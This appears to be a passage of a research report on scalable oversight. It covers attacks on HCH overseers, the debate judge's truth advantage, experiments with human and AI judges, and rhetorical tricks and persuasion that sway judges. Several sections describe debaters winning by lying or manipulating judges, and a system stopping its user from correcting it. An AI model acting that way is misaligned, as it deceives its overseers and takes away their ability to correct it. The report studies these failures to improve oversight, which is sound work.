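Whether $k_A$ is larger than $k_0$ depends on facts about people, and developers could partly test it by looking for attacks. Christiano estimated that someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. If they search for attacks deliberately, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by picking queries at random. From these figures, Christiano thought they could easily check the equivalent of 100 million random queries. The overseer facing these attacks would be a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whose colleagues had briefed them on every danger they could think of, a much higher standard than most paid raters meet.

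Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10<sup>8</sup> random queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10<sup>30</sup>, but did not know where between them attacks would start to appear. These are conjectures. The two numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10<sup>8</sup> combinations, and eight words allow more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Ordinary sentences can be somewhat longer for the same number of bits, because their words are easier to predict. Even so, the range in which Christiano felt safe covers only very short messages, and a short message may be enough to make Hugh ask for the next one.

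A search for attacks that found nothing would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Dai pointed out that testers find only the kinds of attack they are capable of finding, and a slightly smarter opponent may find others. Testers may also miss a failure, because Hugh's answer may look sensible to them even if an argument has subtly misled him. Christiano aimed only for security against opponents no smarter than the best AI that developers could build with the available computing power, but Dai did not see how testing could establish even that.

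### The impoverished overseer

Restricting Hugh to simple queries removes many of his abilities along with his weaknesses. Dai gives the example of a bilingual person, who can translate a sentence but cannot write down everything they know about translating, because much of that knowledge comes to mind only when they read the sentence. If nobody can see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After the task has been split enough times, the group may know no French and be able to suggest only that the asker consult a dictionary.

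Christiano accepted this drawback. The scheme would replace the original human with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common queries. The list is finite, so developers could in principle replace this overseer with a table of Hugh's replies.

Dai argued that the same loss would also affect cooperation. Hugh relies on knowledge he can't put into words when he notices that a request is ambiguous, guesses what the asker would object to, or weighs the request against the asker's other interests. Without that knowledge he would take everything too literally, so the defence against attacks could destroy the helpful behaviour that developers wanted to protect. The group could try to learn what it lacks from outsiders, but showing them long, detailed material exposes them to attacks, and the group won't learn what it needs by asking only tiny questions.

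Slower methods may recover some abilities. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends this with claims about lines and angles. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano concluded that the honest debater can win quite easily, and that a group could therefore classify a picture that none of its members sees whole. Three rounds are weak evidence, though, and a judge has nothing like a pixel to check when the dispute is about the tone of an evasive letter.

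It is still unclear whether enough impoverished overseers could solve arbitrarily hard problems. Quick learners who started out knowing only arithmetic and worked for one day each might learn some algebra and leave notes for their successors. But it's hard to see how they would design a method that depends on calculus unless they blindly followed instructions they didn't understand. Christiano guessed that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will rest on a small core of reasoning that researchers explicitly understand, and a 50% chance that it will rest on a messier core learned from people. He later conceded that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

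### Patterns of thought that repair themselves

Moods and habits of thought may be a greater danger to HCH than bizarre inputs, because they survive rewording much better. A strange string of words that makes one copy of Hugh misbehave spreads only if he passes it on, and a small change in the wording may make it harmless.

An attractor, in mathematics, is a set of states that a process tends to move towards and then stay in. In HCH, it would be a fairly small set of messages such that a person who receives one of them tends to send out another from the same set. Suppose one copy of Hugh receives a despairing answer about the city's prospects and writes a gloomy report. The copy who reads it may be more cheerful, but everything he has been given to read is bleak, so his own report becomes gloomy too. The pattern corrects small deviations even though nobody designed it to. Careful reasoning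 might spread in the same way, but it isn't guaranteed to prevail.

The complexity measure offers little protection against this. People write gloomy reports every day, so k(Q) can be low for each one. A tester who reads a single exchange may find nothing wrong, because the problem appears only over a long chain of exchanges.

A defender of HCH can reply that human research also consists of people influencing one another, so any pattern that ruins HCH could also ruin human work on AI safety. But HCH repeats one person and connects the copies through narrow messages, whereas a research community has different people who can read each other's full work. Developers could make HCH more like a research community by including several people and letting each work for weeks before reporting. Each person would then have more to read, however, and the defence against attacks depends on limiting that.

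### Well-behaved members of a badly behaved group

The group can go wrong even if no copy of Hugh is ever attacked. In Christiano's example, one copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. The copy then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both steps look innocent, but the description is only approximate, and the behaviour that scores highest on it may include stopping the user from correcting the mistake. It would be safer to ask what to do given that the description is a best guess, since that leaves a reason to check with the user. Hugh may need more than good sense to prefer this wording. He also has to know something about how optimisation goes wrong, and Christiano thought researchers still had theoretical work to do before they could teach him this.

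Critics raised a broader objection using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for handling symbols. If one of the replies is a dinner order, the person's own taste in food has no influence on it. Similarly, copies of Hugh who carry out steps of a plan that none of them understands cannot apply their good will to the plan. Christiano replied that harmful behaviour is caused by optimisation pressures within the system. The aim is to start with agents that are free of harmful optimisation and combine them without introducing any. This aim is coherent, but showing that it succeeds requires evidence about how the group works, which choosing a good Hugh doesn't provide.

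### Slow reflection on unfamiliar questions

People have a general way of dealing with unfamiliar questions, which is to think about them philosophically. Dai worries that this takes a long time, sometimes generations, and may be hard for a machine-learning system to learn. In 2025, Dai raised this concern with Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal and was then working on debate at the UK's AI Security Institute. Dai warned that training could present real or simulated judges with kinds of question they have never considered, and that they would then answer in confusion or need far more time than the scheme allows.

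Irving broadly agreed that the problem was real, and proposed assuming only that the judge is right most of the time on a natural range of questions. The debate protocol would report uncertainty when a new class of questions fell too far outside that range. Where people understand part of a subject well, they could also write it down as code or proofs, check it on familiar questions, and then rely on it in place of some human judgements. Irving conceded that the protocol won't be competitive if the questions that matter most all lie too far outside the familiar range.

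Dai doubted that anyone could formalise philosophy quickly enough and with enough confidence. Decision theory, which studies rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data, looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. People also tend to accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Dai hoped that humans left to themselves still make progress over time, but thought this process too fragile to withstand much outside pressure.

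Irving considered the same two theories successes, useful within limits like Newtonian physics. Dai answered that building an AI system that used Newtonian physics to answer every physics question would be disastrous, especially with adversaries around, and that nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories hold. Irving replied that debaters may not need to teach the judge a better theory. They could argue that a question lies beyond the conditions in which people have tested the old theory, which is easier to show. The system would then decline some questions it could answer. Irving thought, though not very confidently, that the world could probably live with that limit unless competition between AI systems rewarded whoever went beyond it.

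Some unfamiliar questions may have no true answer for the judge to miss. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* says that people become less sure how to apply a concept as they extend it from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, and that there is plausibly often no objectively correct way to extend it. Another participant in the 2025 discussion put ethics and decision theory in this category, and considered the need for moral deliberation separate from the problem of getting debate to work. Treating them separately suits a question-answerer limited to technical research, as long as it can tell when a question goes beyond that. Physicists can list the speeds and energies at which they have tested a theory, but there is no such list for moral concepts. The player with the creatures in her game switches off a computer every day, so she may not realise that she faces an unfamiliar question.

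## A judge who is persuaded more by true arguments than by false ones

Debate needs a judge with a truth advantage, meaning one who picks the true answer more often than the false one when both debaters argue as well as they can. A judge who means well, follows the rules and reads only ordinary arguments can still vote for the liar because the liar argued better, and training then rewards lying.

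Take a question with one true and one false answer. Let t be the case that one debater makes for the true answer, and f the case that the other makes for the false one. The truth advantage on that question is

$$A = \max_t \min_f P(\text{judge picks the true answer} \mid t, f) - \frac{1}{2}$$

The debater with the true answer looks for the case that holds up best against the most damaging reply. If the judge then picks the true answer 55% of the time, A is 0.05. If A is negative, the best liar wins more often than the best defender of the truth.

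As in the holiday debate, the judge only needs to recognise a good argument for the answer, not know the answer beforehand. If the judge knew it, the developer could just ask. However good the judge is, though, A is zero when only the debaters have seen how a coin landed, because the judge can't check what they say. A therefore depends on the question and the rules of the debate as well as on the judge.

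A small advantage can be enough for training. A judge who is right 55% of the time is too unreliable to trust with a single decision, but over thousands of debates the debater who defends true answers wins more often, and training reinforces defending them. But the judge must have this advantage on each kind of question. If the advantage is negative on one topic, the judge's error there is systematic, and training produces a system that lies about that topic.

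Experimenters often measure whether judges do better after a debate than before it, which is slightly different from whether true arguments persuade them more than false ones. A judge who is right 85% of the time unaided and 79% of the time after a debate still favours the truth, but would do better without the debate. A judge who goes from 20% to 44% has learned a lot from the debate, but still rewards the liar more often than not. Both patterns have appeared in experiments.

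### The threshold model

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Judges who are biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias can end up giving unbiased verdicts, because an honest debater has a reason to point it out. Other judges like to hear their bias confirmed, and debaters who want to win will confirm it. If this picture is right, debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens those of judges below it.

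Irving and Askell wrote that this model "is only intuition". The region between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell did not know whether most people are above or below the threshold. They hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", like the amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

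Testing the model is difficult because A is defined by best play. If an experimenter picks debaters at random, the honest ones may win only because nobody has practised lying. Human experts have usually spent their careers trying to tell the truth, and when they lie they may hesitate or take longer to answer, which an AI system need not do. An experiment can therefore easily overstate how good judges are.

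The rules of the debate matter too. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science in which even the layperson who judged it in person believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. Two debates prove very little, but the first shows how an honest debater who makes no mistakes can still lose by not knowing what the judge is thinking.

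### What the early experiments found

The first experiments with human judges, summarised by Carro and colleagues, gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on hard questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate did better than consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge, but used language models as debaters. Debate helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

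This last result is the most encouraging for the truth advantage, since it suggests that truth gains more than falsehood as debaters improve. But hiding the text from the judge helps the honest side. The judge starts out close to guessing and has much to learn, and in some of these experiments debaters could show the judge verified quotations, which a liar cannot forge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, using language models as judges, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

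A judge who already believes something false is a harder test, because the debate then has to change the judge's mind as well as supply information.

### Correcting people who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues ran this test with 507 participants over five experiments, using ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger flight. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. Their answers split them roughly equally between right and wrong starting beliefs. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, such as that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or that it only funded exploratory research, and said how confident they were.

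Next they read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two specific statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended an assigned statement, and the participant could ask it questions. In most conditions, participants then answered the same specific question again. In one, they answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether the correction would carry over. The p-values below are adjusted for the number of tests, and values below .05 are conventionally significant.

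| Condition | People or groups | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
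| Debate, then a confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

The main result, in the first row, is that 19 of the 92 people switched from the false statement to the true one after debate, while only 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Half the consultants were defending a falsehood, so we would expect this if a lone advocate is about equally convincing on either side. Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate, raising their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

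The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The 92 people in the first row started at 41%, whereas the other groups of individuals started at 50% to 52% on the same kind of question. If the low start was partly bad luck, some of the rise would have happened if the experimenters had just asked the question again, without a debate. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion, and gained 11 and 4 points from reading it. Across all three groups, 324 people went from about 48% right to 59%, with 58 switching towards the truth and 25 away from it. This gain of about ten points is a better estimate than 16, partly because it comes from more people.

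The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks, because a statistically significant gain in the debate group and no significant gain in the consultancy group do not show that the two groups differ. After the sessions, debate judges were right 57.6% of the time and consultancy judges 48.8%, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The gap in improvement is larger, about 19 points, but part of it comes from the debate group's lower accuracy at the start.

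Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit appears to carry over to related questions, because people ended up about as accurate on the related question as on the original one. That similarity is weak evidence, since the uncertainty is roughly 14 points either way. Accuracy on the related question was 58.4%, with an interval of 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The adjusted p-value is 1.0, the highest possible. Some benefit may have carried over, but the experiment gives little reason to think so.

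Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among people who began with the wrong general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who began with the right one. The first group still chose the false statement more often than the true one, so a developer who used only these people as judges would reward lying more often than honesty on these topics. The same pattern held in every condition of the study, and the first group's accuracy never rose above 48%.

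Group votes were more accurate than individual judgments. The 72 groups never met; the experimenters formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to the more confident members. A simple majority vote was nearly as accurate, at 62.5%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who talked the debate over with others, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If this holds more generally, developers should collect judges' verdicts before letting them talk to one another.

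These debaters were less persuasive than they could have been, because nobody had trained them to win over these judges. Models trained to be truthful may also be less skilled at arguing for falsehoods. The experimenters wrote and assigned both statements, whereas a trained debater could search for the false statement that people find easiest to believe. No experts checked the statements. The experiment shows that truth had an edge of several points in ordinary debates, which is a promising sign about A but not a measurement of it.

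### AI judges and panels

Carro and colleagues had language models, mostly weaker than the debater, judge the same debates, and the change in accuracy depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% without the debate to 90.4% with it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

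The threshold model predicts that a weak judge will collapse as Gemma did, but Claude Sonnet 4 is not weak in the same sense. The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 would then have been too close to the debater to learn much, and the open models too far below it to follow. Human judges fit this explanation less well, since they presumably had one of the largest gaps and still gained from debate. The researchers call their explanation tentative, and people differ from language models in many ways besides ability.

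In another set of tests, the experimenters instructed the models to hold a right or wrong general belief, to imitate the mix of human judges. Debate left Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy almost unchanged. Copies with the right belief improved from 91% to 93%, while copies with the wrong belief fell from 13% to 8%, so reading both sides pushed copies further towards the belief they started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrongly instructed copies instead improved from 4% to 20%. The instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

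Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Members in the minority often gave in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In three-member panels of identical models, members who were alone in being right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while members who were alone in being wrong did so 18% of the time. This might mean that false positions were more persuasive, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for how confident each member was.

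Seven-member panels that mixed several models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while panels of seven identical models got slightly worse. Each member of the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so it's unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped. A developer who replaces human judges with AI judges cannot assume that results from human judges apply to AI judges, even when the debates are identical.

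### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

A judge may be drawn to the truth in an ordinary debate and still be drawn to other things, such as length or technical language. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 participants, each of whom judged one debate about a detective story. The participants had not read the story. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had been most inclined to blame. There were 68 debates on four stories. In 64 of them, one debater used one of four techniques:

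- Anchoring, which arranges the argument so that one early piece of information colours how the judge sees the rest.
- Fallacies, such as misrepresenting the opponent or offering a false choice between two explanations.
- Jargon that sounds expert but adds no evidence.
- Verbosity, which makes the argument longer.

The debater accusing the culprit used the technique in half of these debates, and the debater accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. This let the researchers separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the truth. Judges sided with the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a technique, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of this 17.2-point difference, 8.6 points, is the estimated shift towards whichever side used the technique, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

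The separate estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, since only about 75 people judged each technique. The study supports the claim that the techniques work as a group, but it doesn't show which of them are responsible.

The 8.6-point estimate depends partly on how the researchers chose the debates. They first showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges, and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. Insofar as people and AI models fall for the same things, this raises the estimate, because the jargon or verbosity in these debates had already worked on an AI judge. A typical jargon-filled argument probably has a smaller effect. But some selection of this kind is realistic for debate training,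 which also reinforces whatever wins. A trained debater can practise on a model of the actual judge for much longer than these researchers did, so the effect in training could also be larger than 8.6 points.

Two other features of the design probably made the techniques look stronger. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to do its main job of exposing tricks, such as by pointing out a fallacy or translating the jargon. The verbose speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, and a judge who gives that reason some weight is not necessarily making a mistake.

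In the four debates where neither speaker used a technique, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used one. Compared with these debates, only the second speaker's techniques seem to have had any effect. But only 72 people judged the debates without techniques, so this may be chance.

Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. But the truth always came first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could equally mean that the two stories where it came first were easier. In one of those, a thief steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom and leaves marks in the carpet with pointed heels. A judge who noticed the marks had a good chance of getting it right, while several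 others suspected an innocent colonel with large pockets.

The 30% of judges who correctly said which side had used a technique were less likely to vote for that side (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else), but they were no better at naming the culprit (52%, compared with 51%). The side with the technique was telling the truth half the time, so distrusting that side lost about as many right answers as it gained. In debates where neither side used a technique, 49% of judges still reported bias. Teaching judges to distrust slick arguments may therefore make them harder to manipulate without making them more accurate.

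### How truth and style combine

The two studies measure different things, although one supports debate and the other finds that cognitive biases compromise it. Carro and colleagues measured the net effect of a whole debate by asking people the same question before and after. Liu and colleagues kept the story's facts fixed and measured how much a change of style moved the verdict. They did not ask for an opinion before the debate, so their study cannot show how much debate helps. When the style had not been changed, judges were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. This is discouraging, but four stories with deliberately tempting wrong suspects are too few to conclude much from.

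A simple model shows how both results can be true. Let c be the pull of the true answer's content and s the pull of a technique. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the debater with the true answer uses the technique and 0 otherwise, and define $m_f$ in the same way for the debater with the false answer. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{judge picks the true answer})}{P(\text{judge picks the false answer})} = c + s\,(m_t - m_f)$$

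The 59% accuracy of the 324 people who read a debate corresponds to a c of about 0.35, and the shift in the detective study corresponds to an s of about 0.37. These numbers come from different tasks, so combining them gives only a sense of scale:

| Who uses the technique | Judge picks the true answer |
|---|---|
| Only the debater with the true answer | 67% |
| Both or neither | 59% |
| Only the debater with the false answer | 50% |

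The truth's lead is small enough that a technique that moves verdicts by less than ten points can cancel it. But A is the truth's advantage under best play, when both debaters use whatever works. If the technique is equally useful to both, its effects cancel out and the lead remains. So the fact that judges respond to jargon doesn't by itself show that A is zero or negative.

The danger comes from techniques that help the false side more. Obscure language may do this, since it can hide flaws that a true argument may not have. A rule or training method that makes only honest debaters speak plainly would also help the false side. Tricks can also displace evidence, which would lower c for both sides. Researchers could test this by letting both debaters use every technique and reply to each other's, then checking whether the true answer still wins. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which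 techniques to use, and did not study whether debaters would discover them through training.

Even if the tricks cancel out, the system has still learned to use them. A question-answerer that gives true answers in a manipulative style is better than one that lies, but its users may struggle to tell the two apart.

### A persuader without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The study involved no debate. In most conversations, one persuader tried to change someone's view on a British policy question. AI systems shifted views by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had researched them in advance. In a separate test, AI raised charitable donations more than three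 times as much as professional fundraisers did.

Speed and length seem to explain much of the advantage. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasion, because the coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with only about five per conversation.

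It is more worrying for debate that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up. These are correlations, because the researchers did not vary accuracy on purpose. People were also giving opinions on policy, with no right answer to find, whereas a debate judge is looking for one. Still, the result fits the consultancy groups in the table above, where a lone advocate moved people towards the false statement about as often as towards the true one.

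This study cannot show that debate fails, because the persuader had no opponent to challenge the 37 claims. It does suggest that an opponent would have difficulty, since refuting a one-sentence false claim may take a paragraph, and a debater with limited space cannot answer a long list of them. Carro and colleagues may have protected their judges from such lists by limiting each turn to 100 words. Rules that decide the whole debate on one disputed claim, like those OpenAI used at the end of 2019, offer stronger protection, because the opponent can pick the weakest of the 37 and ignore the rest. The outcome then depends on how well the judge decides that claim.

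## Independence from the system being judged

An overseer is independent if their verdict gives information about the truth beyond what the model's answer already gave. A debate may come down to a single disputed claim, and a judge who settles it by guessing what the model believes adds no such information.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. If the judge always agrees with it, the judged answers are also right 75% of the time, but the judge has not caught a single error. Let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and c the share of its wrong answers that the judge catches. Then

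$$\text{accuracy after judging} = a\,r + (1-a)\,c$$

The judge who always agrees has r = 1 and c = 0, and rewards every answer alike, so the system learns nothing from them. A judge who accepts 80% of the right answers and catches half of the wrong ones is far more useful for training, even though accuracy after judging is 72.5%, slightly worse than agreeing with everything. The answers this judge accepts are right 83% of the time and the ones they reject only 55%, so rewarding accepted answers pushes the system towards the truth.

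To be more accurate than someone who always agrees with the model, a judge needs (1 − a)c > a(1 − r), where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers the judge catches, and r is the share of right answers the judge accepts. If the model is right 75% of the time, the judge must catch wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the factor rises to nineteen, so a judge who rejects one right answer in twenty would have to catch more than 95% of the wrong ones.

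### Bias and reasonable deference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. Automation bias may keep a judge from checking the model's answer. Even a judge who checks it at length may, because of confirmation bias, become more confident in a false belief.

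A person can defer to a better-informed source without having either bias. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, and someone who knows nothing about surgery may be right to trust a model with a good record. But an overseer who defers for good reasons can lose as much independence as one who defers out of bias.

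If a judge knows only that the model is right 75% of the time, the odds that its answer is true are 3 to 1. Suppose the judge then finds evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the answer is false. The odds fall to 3 to 2, a 60% probability, so a rational judge still sides with the model. The evidence lowers the judge's confidence but doesn't change the verdict, so developers who collect only verdicts will miss it. They learn more if they also collect confidence, or ask overseers to assess the evidence without considering the model's record.

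### Judges who know that the model is usually right

People who oversee a capable model will usually know that it is capable. In two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

The first had 192 participants, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

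Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by copying the model's direct answer every time, which was right 75% of the time. Those who had read arguments for both sides reached 73%, which was not significantly lower than the model's accuracy, while the others reached 69%, which was significantly lower.

Across all participants, the model got 192 questions wrong, and people answered 72 of these correctly (38%). Judging from the overall score, people were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. So when people overruled the model, they were right only about four times in ten.

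Some of the 72 right answers owed little to the person's judgement. In 20 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite having got it wrong earlier. In another 12, people had learned nothing useful, seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, or knew the answer from elsewhere. In the remaining 40, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. These 40 cases make up about a fifth of the model's errors. People would find it harder to catch the errors of a model that didn't contradict itself.

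People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and were more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, and their planned tests found no overall benefit. The probabilities these people gave were also less accurate on average, perhaps because confidently agreeing with the model scores well when it is right three times out of four.

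The other experiment allowed much more checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's reasoned answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

This guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The guided group moved less than the other group towards the model's answer when it was right, but just as far when it was wrong. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

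Online research made both groups more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened with later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less sure of a false answer as they learn more. Either the web pages were misleading or people misjudged what they found. The researchers suspect that people became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

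One of the Lojban questions shows how easily this could happen. It asks for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differ by a single word. GPT-4's list includes checking the opening words, which are the same in both options. Someone who looks them up will find that GPT-4 translated them correctly and may trust it more, without having learned anything about which option is better.

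Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. This group was very small and not randomly assigned, but the contrast suggests that seeing the answer pulls both weak and strong participants towards the model's own score. The 2026 version of *Confirmation bias* cautions that its negative results apply to the simple schemes it tested and are weak evidence about the promise of oversight methods in general.

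### When the judges have copied the answers

When overseers lose their independence from a model, the model can appear to have improved. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, and showed some of them labels suggested by GPT-4. When five people labelled an excerpt without help, a majority of them chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels. When labellers could see the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%.

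The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using an F1 score, which measures how well two sets of labels match on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, another model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The task is subjective, so the unaided labels are not necessarily correct, but the models' labels were the same in both comparisons and only the human labels differed. The suggestions also made people agree with one another more, so comparing raters would not have exposed the problem.

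### Sandwiching

Researchers can measure how many errors an overseer catches only if someone knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who check the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position that everyone will be in once models know more than any expert. Cotra's example was a group with no medical training trying to get a model to give only sound medical advice.

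*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of such a test. It used a chat model far weaker than today's, and answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered 100 four-choice questions while chatting with the model, and later answered another 100 without it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test, with five minutes for each question about a story of about 5,000 words.

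| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model clearly did better than either alone, but still worse than experts. The researchers were cautious about this result. They had revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody can do for a real overseer, although accuracy improved by less than a point between the first and second halves of the work. They had also removed the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because those two knew too much for the test to count as sandwiching. On exam questions where the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was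 right only 81% of the time.

The reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* also found that, on the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. A replication found a larger gap. If careful questioning were exposing the model's errors, we might expect longer conversations to produce right answers more often. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations.

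A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could explain. People who score 57% on four-choice questions could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they answer that 43% themselves and copy the model on the others, where we assume it is also right 57% of the time, their accuracy is

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

This matches the observed 75% without supposing that anyone caught an error on a question they could not already answer. The calculation assumes that the model was as accurate on questions people found hard as on the rest, which is probably generous. On the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the observed 77%, and the reanalysis found no link there between longer conversations and wrong answers. People may have done some real checking on that task, since several asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the story.

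The strategy improves accuracy less as models get better. If a model is right 90% of the time on questions whose answers people don't know, the strategy adds about 4 points instead of 18. It adds nothing once the model correctly answers every question its overseers can.

### Teams that do worse than their better member

Bowman and colleagues' result was also unusual among studies of people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but an average of 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

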